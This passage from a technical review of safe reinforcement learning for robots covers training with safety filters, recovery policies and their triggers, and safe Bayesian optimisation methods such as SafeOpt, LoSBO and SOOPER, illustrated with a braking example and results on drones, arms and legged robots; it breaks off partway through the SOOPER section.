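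Later versions relax some requirements. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the hand-written limit with a learned one, but the robot then learns more slowly in tasks where the best policy stays clear of the limits. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from July 2026, aims to make exploration more efficient. Its evidence comes from three simulated tasks, two with air hockey arms and one with a drone.

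### Training with the filter on

A builder can also train a policy in simulation without a filter and add one before deploying the robot. Because the policy was trained without the filter's corrections, it may keep pushing the robot towards a limit while the filter keeps pushing it back. The robot then jerks back and forth, which control engineers call *chattering*.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested whether it helps to have the filter on from the start of training. Their simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly would break the limits. Their filter planned 20 steps ahead and accepted an action only if it could find a plan that ended in a region where a simple controller could keep the drone safe.

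They made three changes to ordinary training. The filter corrected every action, the reward fell in proportion to the square of each correction, and episodes began only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan. They trained each version five times and tested it, with the filter on, from 100 starting points.

With all three changes, the drone broke a limit in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% in ordinary training and 67.0% with the best of several penalties for violations. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always return an answer. The final score rose from 200 to 214 out of a possible 250, but the best penalty reached 210 without any filter during training, so the filter's advantage over it was mainly in safety.

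The filter made each training step about five times slower, but the drone needed far fewer steps. The researchers then trained policies for a real Crazyflie in a more detailed simulation and flew each one five times, again with the filter on. Training with the filter raised the score from 264 to 316 out of 375. A policy trained instead with a penalty scored 312.

In the same experiments, the score of the best policy fell from 214 to 31 when the researchers switched the filter off after training. The policy had come to rely on the filter's corrections. A larger penalty for corrections restored the average score, but all the policies still broke limits without the filter.

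Yang and colleagues set out to train a policy that does not need the filter afterwards. They combined a barrier filter with a reward penalty for proposals that the filter would have to correct. In their first test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and they measured success in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training method | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
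| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with the filter alone performed worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained the ordinary way. Most of what the policy retained came from the penalty, since adding the filter raised success by less than one percentage point. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training. It also helped somewhat when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. With the filter off, the combined method then succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone.

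They then trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation and ran the policy on the real machine without a filter. For obstacles, h was the gap between the robot and a cylinder around the obstacle. For stairs, it was the distance from the swinging foot to the front of the next step. The real G1 steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed steps 0.3 m high, where it caught its foot and stumbled under a policy from ordinary training. These demonstrations do not establish a failure rate. In simulation, removing the filter raised failures from 1% to about 7%, so a robot that can run the filter during operation is probably safer with it on.

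### Whether a filter limits what the robot can learn

Many researchers think filtering trades performance for safety. A filter forbids some actions, and the robot cannot discover the value of an action it never tries. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, give this as a reason to add the filter only after training. Liu and colleagues saw a mild case of the trade-off in a simulated navigation task. With the setting that slowed the robot most near obstacles, it never collided but failed to reach its target in time.

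Oh and colleagues answer the objection with a theorem. They define a *perfect* filter as one that does two things in every state from which failure is avoidable:

- It replaces every action that could take the robot to a state from which failure may be unavoidable.
- It leaves every other action exactly as the policy proposed it.

They prove that a robot training behind such a filter never fails, whatever the learning algorithm does. They also prove that any algorithm that finds the best policy in ordinary problems will find it here too, and that this policy, with the filter still on, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

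The filter does not change the best achievable reward, as long as failure is forbidden both with and without it. To the learning algorithm, the filter is part of the world, and a corrected action is just an action with an unexpected result, like pushing against a wall and not moving forward. Every policy that never fails is still available, because the filter does not change its actions. The filter also does not make a better policy possible, because the robot carries out only safe actions, whatever the policy proposes.

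The theorem does not cover how long learning takes. It also compares the filtered robot only with policies that never fail. If reckless driving earns more reward, the filter reduces the reward by design.

Its conditions are demanding. Every episode must start in a state from which failure is avoidable, which the drone researchers ensured by checking each starting state. The dynamics, the reward and the filter must stay the same throughout. Worn brakes violate this condition by changing the dynamics, as does a filter that adapts during learning, such as the Turtlebot's. The robot must also use the same filter after training as during it.

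The hardest condition to meet is that the filter be perfect, and even the simple barrier filter with ρ = 0.5 is not. In the braking example, an acceleration of −0.5 m/s² is safe because it leaves a margin of almost 3 cm, but this filter replaces it with −1.05 m/s², so the wheeled robot can never make the fastest safe approach to the wall. The objection is right in this case, because the filter slows the approach and no amount of training will recover the lost time.

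Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car with more than 40 observed quantities, too many for an exact reachability calculation. Both filters used a learned backup policy. The first relied on a learned estimate of V and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two unfiltered methods. The second simulated each proposed action followed by the backup policy, and accepted the action only if the car came to a stop safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. With either filter, the final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods, and in one task the second filter made learning considerably faster.

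This is good evidence that a filter can be useful without being perfect. But the second filter worked in a simulated world, where a simulator could predict what would happen and a stationary car was always safe. A real robot has no exact copy of its surroundings, and a walking robot cannot simply stop mid-stride.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), including three of the researchers behind the theorem, report the newest test in *Turning Safety into Competence*. They trained four-legged Unitree Go2 robots to play a touchdown game in which a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In simulation, a policy trained with the filter won 76.5% of its games. When the researchers added the same filter to four other policies only after training, the share of games without a violation rose by up to 22 percentage points, but no win rate rose by more than about 7 points, and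 one fell. These policies kept producing unsafe moves, and the filter's corrections disrupted their play.

Against a human opponent, a real Go2 with the filter stayed safe in 8 of 10 rounds as attacker and 9 of 10 as defender. It completed its task in 7 of 10 rounds in each role, more than any of the four alternatives. A perfect filter would have kept it safe in every round. Wu and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out what their extension of the theorem to competitive games guarantees when the filter is imperfect.

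The evidence therefore favours filtering during training, and there is little support for the fear that filtering necessarily hurts the robot's performance. Performance suffers when a particular filter is too cautious, and the builder can often reduce that excess caution with a better model. For a robot that learns on the job, there is little alternative to filtering, because training without a filter means accepting the accidents.

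### When the model is wrong

A small error in a filter's predictions can make it fail. At 1.5 m/s, the wheeled robot needs 0.5625 m to stop once it starts to slow. If it is 0.7 m from the wall and its brakes respond one control step late, it travels 0.15 m before slowing, which leaves only 0.55 m. A filter that doesn't model the delay would classify the state as safe, but the robot would hit the wall.

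Liu and colleagues measured the effect in simulated air hockey by giving ATACOM a wrong figure for the arm's top speed. When the figure was too high, ATACOM issued commands the arm could not follow, and violations generally increased. When it was too low, violations decreased but shots were weaker. Even with the correct figure, the arm broke a limit in 0.1% of training episodes, mainly because the controller ran at only 50 steps per second and did not follow its commands exactly.

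Muraccioli and colleagues found a larger error in the manufacturer's model of a real Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints. The model's mass was off by more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's weight. They improved the model and added software that estimates unexplained forces from the robot's movements. They then added a barrier filter to a walking policy already trained with a safe reinforcement learning method, and ran each version for about a minute.

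The filter reduced the H1's limit violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second, or by 92%. Almost all of the improvement was in motor torque, where violations fell from 8.97 per second to none. Joint speed violations fell only from 1.05 to 0.80 per second, and rose to 1.32 with a second version of the filter. In simulation, where the model was almost exact, both versions eliminated all violations.

Their analysis shows that if the model is wrong about a joint's acceleration by at most δ, the joint can exceed its speed limit by at most δ/λ. With an error of 0.5 rad/s² and λ = 10 per second, that is 0.05 rad/s. The builder can subtract this amount from the limit in advance, but only if δ is known. The drone researchers also had trouble bounding the error. Their largest measured error on the real Crazyflie was 0.127, but they set the filter for 0.052 because they treated the largest values as outliers.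 The filter's guarantee does not hold when the error exceeds 0.052.

A filter with an accurate model still enforces only the limits in its formulas. In 200 simulated trials with aggressive walking commands, the filtered H1 broke none of its limits, which did not include staying upright, but every trial ended in a fall. The median time before the end of a trial rose from 2.6 to 3.1 seconds.

### When no safe action is left

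The optimisation problem sometimes has no solution. One cause is a barrier function that ignores what the brakes can do. For position limits, Muraccioli and colleagues use a formula that, applied to the wheeled robot with their basic setting, becomes

u ≤ −λv + (λ²/4)x

At 0.7 m and 1.5 m/s, λ = 4 gives u ≤ −3.2 m/s², which is harder braking than the robot can manage, even though −0.16 m/s² would be enough. With λ = 10, the formula permits the original request of +1 m/s², and the robot can no longer stop in time. The formula is sound for a robot with unlimited braking, but on a real robot the builder has to tune λ to the brakes or derive h from them, as in the stopping-distance rule.

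Several limits can also conflict. Liu and colleagues had a simulated robot cross an area with ten obstacles moving in circles at up to the robot's own top speed. Even when ATACOM received the obstacles' exact velocities, the robot failed in 10% of 1,000 episodes because the obstacles sometimes left it no way out. When ATACOM treated the obstacles as stationary at each step, the robot failed in 66%. To avoid being trapped, the robot has to look further ahead, for example with reachability, so that it never enters a gap where it could be trapped.

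On uneven ground, the H1's filter found no solution in about 5% of cases with one version and 11% with the other. The researchers tried having the joints only resist motion until a solution existed again, and they also tried temporarily letting the original policy act with limited torque. Neither response carries a guarantee, and the robot stayed up for about the same time with both, typically 10 to 11 seconds. Another option is to hand control to a recovery policy that has learned to get out of such situations.

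## Switching to a recovery policy when failure is near

A safety filter corrects one action at a time and needs a model. A builder without a good model can use two policies instead. The *learner policy* practises the task. The *recovery policy* has the sole job of returning the robot to a stable state when failure is near, such as standing upright or waiting well clear of a wall. The recovery policy often keeps control for many steps, and it usually stays fixed while the learner trains.

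### One pass through the loop

1. At each step, a *trigger* estimates how close the robot is to failure.
2. While the risk stays below a threshold, the learner policy drives.
3. When the risk passes the threshold, the recovery policy takes over.
4. Once the robot is safe again, the learner policy resumes.

For the wheeled robot, the recovery policy could brake fully and then back away from the wall. The switch could depend on the time left before impact at the present speed. At 2 m/s on the dry floor, the robot needs 1 metre to stop, and it travels another 0.2 metres during the control step in which the switch happens. Without braking, it would cover those 1.2 metres in 0.6 s, so the recovery policy has to take over at least 0.6 s before impact.

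If the recovery policy hands control back to the learner as soon as the risk falls below the threshold, the learner may steer straight back into danger, and control then keeps switching between the two policies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a Google study, used a stricter rule in simulation. Before each handover, an approximate model predicted the robot's states over the next 0.16 s under the learner's control. If any predicted state would set off the trigger again, the recovery policy kept control.

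In a simulated "catwalk" task, where the robot walks with its left and right feet close together, looking ahead 0.32 s reduced falls from 551 to 204 compared with no prediction. The recovery policy was in use almost twice as often, but the reward hardly changed.

### Where the trigger and the recovery policy come from

Yang and colleagues designed their trigger by hand. For the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing 12.7 kg, the recovery policy took over in any of these cases:

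- The body was lower than 0.2 m or higher than 0.3 m.
- It tilted more than about 15 degrees.
- It moved sideways faster than 0.5 m/s or rolled faster than 0.5 radians per second.

They derived the first version from how far the robot would have to step to catch itself, then adjusted it on the real A1 while a random policy controlled the robot. Their count of falls in training does not include any falls during that adjustment. In simulation, they trained the recovery policy under random pushes and rewarded it for standing still at the right height. On the real robot, a conventional controller tuned in simulation worked better than the trained network, possibly because it had fewer parameters to get wrong.

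In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) also used a hand-written trigger, based on tilt, but kept a trained recovery policy. They trained it in simulation with varied mass, friction and pushes, starting from a wide range of poses, so that one policy could serve several tasks. They advise against learning the trigger in simulation, because the learned boundary between safe and unsafe states often doesn't match the real robot's.

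Li and colleagues trained their recovery policy on recordings of an operator steering the arm out of near-failures. Their trigger is the learned failure model described earlier, which predicts the next H steps under the learner policy and adds up the predicted costs:

risk = Σ γᵢ ĉᵢ, for i = 0 to H

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted failure cost i steps ahead, and the weight γᵢ shrinks with i. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy's action replaces the learner's. In simulation, using a *safety critic* instead of this risk estimate increased failures in all four tasks, and by 92% in one where the robot kicks a ball. A safety critic is a function that estimates the chance of future failure without predicting the steps in between. Replacing the recovery policy with planning inside the learned model also increased failures in every task.

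A system from July 2026 has no learned recovery policy at all. AutoSERL, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, built for robot arms, stores the path of the arm's hand from a single demonstration. The builder marks two points on this path, one at a safe distance from the object and one where the arm is in stable contact with it. Two geometric rules then do the work:

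- If the hand strays more than 2 cm from the section of the path where it should be, a motion planner guides it to within 5 mm of the nearest point there. The system skips this correction if it would take the hand backwards along the path.
- If the hand makes less than 5 mm of progress along the path in 20 steps while between the marked points, the system treats it as stuck. The planner moves it to the safe point, and the arm replays the demonstration from there to the contact point.

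The interventions end for good once the robot completes an episode successfully with fewer than ten of them.

### Steps that the learner did not control

Suppose the learner outputs a command to speed up, the recovery policy brakes instead, and the wheeled robot stops safely. The training data now contain a command to speed up followed by a safe stop, and the builder has to prevent the learner from treating speeding up as safe in that situation.

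Yang and colleagues kept the action the learner requested in the data but subtracted 1 from the reward for every step under recovery. The recovery policy then acts as part of the learner's environment, much as a safety filter does, and the penalty trains the learner to avoid states that trigger recovery. Li and colleagues instead recorded the action that the recovery policy carried out, so the learner trained on safer actions than its own.

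Switching to a recovery policy can distort learning. PPO, a widely used algorithm for legged robots, improves a policy using actions that the same policy chose. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) point out that treating recovery steps as if the learner had chosen them biases the result. The standard correction weights each action by how likely the learner was to choose it, relative to the recovery policy. This fails when the recovery policy always gives the same action in the same state, because such a policy has no probability density to put in the formula.

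Their solution drops the recovery steps from the policy update but keeps their consequences. The direction in which to change the policy is

∇J = E[ ( Σ mₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) × R ]

where mₜ is 1 if the learner was in control at step t and 0 otherwise, and R is the total reward of the episode, including what happened under recovery. If careless driving leads to a bad recovery, the learner's earlier actions still count against it. In practice, PPO uses an approximation of this formula. SafeExplorer also trains the learner to imitate the recovery policy, but only in recoveries that succeeded.

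The imitation made a large difference where the recovery policy was weak. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, about 9% of recoveries failed. Without imitation, Ant fell about 35,000 times during training and hardly learned to move. With it, Ant fell 866 times and reached 15 times the reward.

On a simulated Unitree Go1, SafeExplorer had 830 falls, compared with 17,458 for PPO without a recovery policy. But the robot had already fallen 5,469 times while training the recovery policy, and counting those falls reduces the improvement from 21-fold to 2.8-fold. The extra falls matter little in simulation, but anyone who has to train the recovery policy on a real robot must count them.

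### Results on real robots

| System and task | Real training | Failures in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, A1, efficient walking | 45 minutes | 0 falls | 34% less energy than the normal trot |
| Same, catwalk | 29 minutes | 0 falls | feet 41% closer together than normal |
| Same, balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | fewer than 5 falls | up to 4 jumps in a row |
| SLowRL, Go2, jumping | 60 minutes | no separate count for the real robot | mean reward rose from −19 to −7 |
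| Li and colleagues, three arm tasks | 50 episodes per task | 73.1% fewer than without protection | average return 11.3% above the starting policy |
| AutoSERL, six arm tasks | 8 to 45 minutes per task | no count | 50 successes in 50 tests on every task |

In the Google study, a legged robot learned on the floor for most of an hour without a fall. The robot, an A1, learned efficient walking and the catwalk from scratch, while two-leg balancing started from a policy trained in simulation. Predicting the learner's path before each handover required too much computation for the real robot, so the recovery policy kept control for one second each time.

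The share of steps under recovery dropped from 20% to almost none in efficient walking, but only from 82.5% to 67.5% in two-leg balancing, where the recovery policy still controlled most steps at the end. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) reports four falls in the balancing task. The researchers did not run a full comparison without a recovery policy, because without one the robot fell before completing the ten runs needed for a single policy update.

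SLowRL starts from a policy trained in simulation and changes only a small set of its weights. For each layer of the network, the new weights are

W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ holds the original weights, which stay fixed. B is a single column of numbers and A a single row. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, but B and A together have only 512 numbers to train. This limits how far an update can damage the walking skill that the robot already has.

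Over four training runs, updating all the weights led to an average of 69 jumping failures without a recovery policy and 17.5 with one. Combining the recovery policy with the small update reduced the average to 2. For trotting, the corresponding averages were 14.25, 7.5 and 0. The recovery policy and the small update therefore both seem to help, though Daneshmand and colleagues did not test the small update alone. They also give conflicting figures for jumping and do not say whether these failures happened on the real robot or in simulation.

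The learning results on the real Go2 cover only jumping. In that task, training that updated all the weights and used the same recovery policy stalled at a mean reward of about −15. The reported 46.5% saving in training time comes from simulation. It matches the average of two tests that moved the policy from one simulator to another, which saved 38% for trotting and 55% for jumping.

The evidence from Li and colleagues is much stronger for safety than for performance. The 11.3% matches the average improvement over their method's own starting scores, so the arm still learned under protection. The unprotected method improved more, by about 15%, but from a lower start. Their method's final scores were about 9% higher on average, with nearly all of that lead coming from one task, pushing an object past a moving obstacle. It finished slightly behind on the task with the fragile object.

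After training for as long as AutoSERL, an existing method called SERL, which started with 20 demonstrations but had no interventions, succeeded in at most 20 of 50 tests on any task. On five of the six tasks, AutoSERL trained at least as fast as HIL-SERL, in which a person corrects the robot by remote control. All these tests used fixed starting positions.

However, Liu and colleagues do not report on collisions or damage, so their results are weak evidence of safety. Their arm avoids obstacles only to the extent that the demonstrator kept clear of them. When they removed the replay rule but kept the rule against straying, the arm learned less well than with no interventions, because the remaining rule could guide it into positions where it got stuck.

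### How this compares with a safety filter

A recovery policy needs less knowledge of the robot than a filter does. The A1's controller used a rough model, but its trigger on hardware used only limits on height, tilt and speed. Li and colleagues learned a model of the arm from recordings instead of writing one down. A recovery policy trained with many different masses may also tolerate an error in the robot's listed weight that would make a filter miscalculate.

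There is usually no proof that a recovery policy will succeed. With an accurate model, a control barrier function can show that a safe action exists, whereas a trigger shows only that the robot has reached a state from which recovery has usually worked. Yang and colleagues prove a theorem, but it bounds how much model errors reduce task performance in a simplified linear system. The theoretical analysis by Li and colleagues assumes that the recovery policy picks safe actions with high probability. A builder who needs a proof has to use a prior policy that is provably safe from every state where the switch can happen.

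The filter can be combined with a recovery policy. On the H1 humanoid, for example, the filter could enforce the joint limits, and a recovery policy could try to keep the robot from falling, which the joint limits do not address.

The recovery policy, like a filter, is safer to leave on after training. The simulated Go1 trained with SafeExplorer still fell in about four in ten episodes when the researchers switched recovery off.

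### Signs of trouble

If recoveries often begin correctly but end in failure, the switch probably comes too late. This can begin partway through training as the learner gets faster. Suppose the builder sets the wheeled robot's threshold at 0.35 s, which is just enough for it to stop in time at 1 m/s. Once the learner drives at 2 m/s, the switch comes 0.7 m from the wall and braking starts at 0.5 m, so the robot hits the wall at 1.4 m/s.

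When the trigger switches too often, the recovery policy controls a large share of the steps, and that share does not shrink over time. In the simulated catwalk, Yang and colleagues halved the sideways speed and roll rate that set off the trigger. Falls dropped only from 335 to 275, while the reward dropped by more than half. On the real A1, they compared their trigger with Recovery RL, an earlier method that relies on a safety critic. Neither method led to a fall in the first batch of catwalk runs, but the recovery policy controlled 75.6% of the steps with Recovery RL and 6.8% with Yang and colleagues' trigger. Under Recovery RL, the learning policy therefore controlled only about a quarter of the steps and collected little experience of its task.

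Interventions can also go on for too long. When Liu and colleagues never turned them off in a drawer-opening task, the success rate peaked and then declined, partly because the policy had come to rely on the corrections.

The recovery policy may also encounter states that were absent from its training. In simulation, the robot fell in 9.5% of training runs while learning to pace, a gait in which the legs on each side move together, but in only 2.5% while learning the catwalk. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the recovery policy's different gait, because the sudden change made the robot wobble. AutoSERL has a similar weakness because it relies on a single path, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot recover well when a task can fail in many different ways.

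A weak recovery policy can cause more failures than having none. On a simulated two-legged walker, Daneshmand and colleagues found that training with weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as training without one.

### Choosing the threshold from logged data

The builder can estimate the effect of a threshold from three quantities in the logs:

failures per episode ≈ N × q + m

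The average number of failures per episode is Nq + m, where N is the number of switches per episode, q is the share of recoveries that fail, and m is the number of failures per episode that happen without a switch. If the wheeled robot switches twice per episode, 2% of recoveries fail, and the trigger misses one collision per 100 episodes, the robot averages 2 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05 failures per episode, which is the whole safety budget from the earlier example.

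To measure q, the builder records the robot's state at every switch, starts the recovery policy from each of these states in simulation, and counts the failures. Daneshmand and colleagues did this for SafeExplorer and found that recovery succeeded from 91.3% of the states on Ant and 97.0% on the Go1. They recommend a similar test before task training begins, using states from which the robot would otherwise fall. In their study of the two-legged walker, this test predicted how well a recovery policy would work, but the policy's reward in its own training did not.

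If none of n independent replays fails, the builder can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, so showing that q is under 2% takes about 150 replays without a failure. This bound may not hold on the real robot if the simulator is inaccurate.

The builder should repeat the measurement for several thresholds, because the earliest switch is not always the safest. Daneshmand and colleagues trained the simulated Go1 with the switch at four fixed distances from its normal upright posture:

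| Distance at which recovery starts (share of the maximum) | Falls in training | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,010 | 2,852 |
| 50% | 390 | 5,409 |
| 75% | 813 | 5,558 |
| 100% | 1,466 | 5,817 |

Switching at 50% led to about a quarter as many falls as switching at 100%, with 7% less reward. At 25%, both falls and reward were worse. Switching early lowers q only if the recovery policy handles the states where it takes over well, and it can raise N enough to increase total failures. SafeExplorer starts with a very small switching distance and widens it during training. On Ant, this worked far better than any fixed distance, while on the Go1 the fixed 50% setting did about as well.

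Once the recovery policy takes over, the robot's logs can't show whether the learner would have crashed. They therefore record failed recoveries and missed dangers, but don't identify unnecessary switches. To estimate those, the builder can let the learner continue from the same recorded states in simulation. It also helps to choose the switching threshold on one set of episodes and check it on another, since a threshold can fit the first set by luck.

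The chosen threshold is valid only for the conditions covered by the logs. If the wheeled robot drives at 2 m/s on a floor where it can brake at only 1 m/s², the recovery policy has to take control 1.1 s before impact instead of 0.6 s. The builder should therefore start with a longer warning time on a new floor and shorten it only after collecting new data.

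## Starting from a safe policy and widening what it may do

A builder who already has a safe policy, even a slow one, can often get the safety proof that a recovery policy lacks. The robot starts with the safe policy and departs from it only where its data show that doing so is safe, so it may do more as it learns.

### Why the first action needs prior knowledge

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about the dynamics. Suppose the wheeled robot is in front of the wall and has two commands, A and B. A might brake and B speed up, or the reverse, and there are no data yet to rule out either possibility. Either command could therefore send the robot into the wall. Sending no command may not be safe either, since the robot could be on a slope.

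To certify a first policy, called the *prior policy*, the builder needs a set of possible dynamics that includes the true dynamics, and a policy that is safe under all of them. For example, if the wheeled robot's brakes slow it by at least 1 m/s² on every patch of floor, a policy that always keeps twice the dry stopping distance is safe. The prior policy can come from three places.

The first is a simulator. The builder estimates how far the simulator can be from reality and trains a policy that stays within the budget under any error up to that size. Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policies for their simulated tests with SPiDR, the method described earlier that penalises disagreement between simulators.

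A starting policy can also come from recorded data. A program learns the policy from logs without moving the robot, and a penalty keeps the policy away from situations that the logs hardly cover. But someone has to collect the logs safely. Wendl and colleagues used a policy trained in simulation to record 25,000 steps, about ten minutes of driving, on a real race car.

The builder can also write a controller by hand, such as one that brakes. This takes little effort, but it may slow down learning. In one simulated test, a robot had to reach a goal half the usual size. It stayed within its budget when it fell back on a hand-written braking rule, but it learned more slowly than when it fell back on a policy trained for the larger goal. The two versions also used different learning algorithms, so the fallback may not explain the whole difference.

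A very cautious prior policy does not seem to worsen the final result. Wendl and colleagues started the same task from three prior policies that differed in caution, and the robot reached near-optimal performance within budget from all three.

### Gaussian processes

Before the robot tries a new setting, it needs a prediction of the result and an idea of how wrong it could be. A *Gaussian process* estimates an unknown function from a few noisy measurements and gives both a best guess and a standard deviation for every input. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and grows further away. How quickly it grows depends on the *kernel*, a formula the builder chooses to express how closely the function's values at two inputs are related.

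Let the wheeled robot approach the wall at 1.5 m/s, and let the setting a be the distance from the wall at which it starts to brake, between 0.5 and 1 m. The unknown function is the gap that remains when the robot has stopped. On the dry floor this is a − 0.5625 m, but the robot does not know that. A common kernel is

k(a, a′) = s² exp( −(a − a′)² / (2ℓ²) )

where s is the typical size of the function's values and ℓ is the distance over which they change noticeably. After some trials, the prediction for a new setting a is

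mean(a) = kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance(a) = k(a, a) − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

Here y lists the measured gaps and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The vector k holds the kernel values between a and the settings already tried, the matrix K holds the kernel values among those settings, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose that s is 0.5 m, ℓ is 0.4 m and the measurements are exact. The builder knows that braking at 1 m is safe, and a trial there leaves a gap of 0.44 m. The prediction for braking at 0.9 m is then 0.42 m, plus or minus 0.25 m (two standard deviations), so even the low end of the range leaves a gap. For braking at 0.8 m, the prediction is 0.39 m, plus or minus 0.47 m, which includes a collision. If the robot chooses settings in whole centimetres, 0.84 m is the latest braking point it can treat as safe.

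The robot now tries 0.84 m and measures a gap of 0.28 m. With this second measurement, the latest braking point it can trust moves 12 cm, from 0.84 m to 0.72 m.

### SafeOpt

*SafeOpt*, an algorithm from 2015, repeats this procedure while also looking for the best setting. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a modified version to tune the controller of a drone with four rotors. They measured how well the drone flew with each setting and required this score, J, to stay above a minimum, J_min. Their reasoning was that an unstable drone scores badly. If l(a) and u(a) are the lower and upper ends of the error bar for setting a, each round goes as follows:

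1. Find the safe set, which contains every setting with l(a) ≥ J_min.
2. Within it, find the settings that might be the best, meaning those whose u(a) is at least as high as the highest l of any setting.
3. Also find the settings that might enlarge the safe set. A setting qualifies if a score as high as u(a) would make at least one new setting safe.
4. From these two groups, try the setting with the widest error bar on the real drone, and update the Gaussian process.

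The method needs only the form of the controller and one setting that keeps the drone stable, not a model of the drone. In the experiments, it started from a poor controller and found the best settings without a failure. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which has no safe set, tends to try settings far from the initial one because distant trials are more informative. Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that it therefore often tries unstable controllers early on.

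In the braking example, the safety measure (the gap) differs from the performance measure (the time taken). *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended SafeOpt to such cases, allowing any number of separate safety limits.

SafeOpt can tune only a few numbers, because it checks a grid of all their combinations. Three settings with 100 values each already give a million points. But a few numbers can be enough to steer a large policy. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on recorded episodes to choose actions that match two targets, one for total reward and one for total cost. The network often misses these targets, so their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL, starts with a cautious pair, measures the resulting reward and cost, and gradually tries targets further from that pair,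 much as SafeOpt does. It kept the average cost within budget on all nine simulated tasks, while the same type of network with untuned targets exceeded the budget on two. The guarantee of near-optimality covers only the choice of targets, so a network trained on overly cautious driving may still drive too cautiously.

### A bound that users cannot know

SafeOpt is safe only if its error bars contain the true function. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) identifies two reasons why they may not.

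One is a shortcut in the software. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, all earlier implementations replaced the width that the theory requires with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations. The drone experiment did the same. In the version of the theory that Vignola and colleagues use, the number of standard deviations is

β = B + √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(m/δ)) )

where δ is the accepted probability of error, m is the number of functions to estimate, and γ measures how much the data can reveal about them. For one function and δ = 0.05, the square root alone is at least 2.8.

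The other reason is B, which is harder to fix. B is an upper bound on the function's *RKHS norm*, a number that is large when the function varies more, or more abruptly, than the kernel leads one to expect. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that belongs to a kernel.) In the braking example, the builder would have to state this bound for the gap function before knowing the function. Fiedler and colleagues argue that builders cannot derive it from ordinary engineering knowledge. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer paper behind this argument, they say they know of no practical case in which anyone has derived such a bound. In their numerical experiments, SafeOpt with properly calculated error bars stayed safe when B was valid but had significant safety violations when it was not.

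Their repair, LoSBO, no longer relies on the Gaussian process for safety. It uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, which is the most that the function can change per unit of change in the setting, and the largest possible measurement error E. If the robot measured y at setting a, then the true value at another setting a′ is at least

y − E − L |a − a′|

and the robot may try a′ if this is above the safety threshold. The Gaussian process only helps to choose among the safe settings, so an error in it can waste trials without endangering the robot.

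A builder can often work out L from physics. If the brakes slow the wheeled robot by between 1 and 2 m/s², depending on the floor, moving the braking point by 1 cm moves the stopping point by at most 2 cm, so L = 2. With a measurement error of up to 2 cm, the 0.44 m gap at a braking point of 1 m is enough to certify every braking point down to 0.8 m.

An L that is too small is also dangerous. Suppose the last 0.8 m of floor is wet, so that braking at 1 m leaves a gap of only 7.5 cm. With L = 1.2, the rule would approve braking at 0.96 m, and the robot would hit the wall. With L = 2, the rule would reject that braking point.

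The original SafeOpt also used a Lipschitz constant, but Berkenkamp and colleagues removed it because they saw it as one more number to tune. That was probably worse for safety, since an engineer can at least reason about how fast a stopping distance changes. However, Fiedler and colleagues tested LoSBO only in numerical experiments on synthetic and benchmark functions, so there is still little evidence of how it performs on real machines.

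### SOOPER

A neural network policy has far too many weights for SafeOpt. In January 2026, Wendl and colleagues published SOOPER, which lets the learner policy change freely but controls whether the robot follows it or the prior policy at each step. This resembles switching to a recovery policy, but a running account of cost triggers the switch, and a proof covers the whole system.

SOOPER learns a model of the dynamics with error bars. In episode n, it treats a model f as plausible if, for every state s and action a,

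|f(s, a) − μₙ(s, a)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(s, a)

where μₙ is the best guess of the next state, σₙ is its standard deviation and βₙ sets the width of the error bars. A plausible model must also have passed this test in all earlier episodes, so the set of plausible models can only shrink. Before the first episode, the set represents what the builder knows from a simulator or recorded data. The prior policy has to stay within the budget under every model in it.

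When the learner proposes an action, SOOPER estimates the cost of taking it and then following the prior policy for the rest of the episode. Ideally it would use the highest cost under any plausible model, but finding that model is computationally intractable. Instead, it makes the prediction with the best-guess model and adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ ‖σₙ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ) ]

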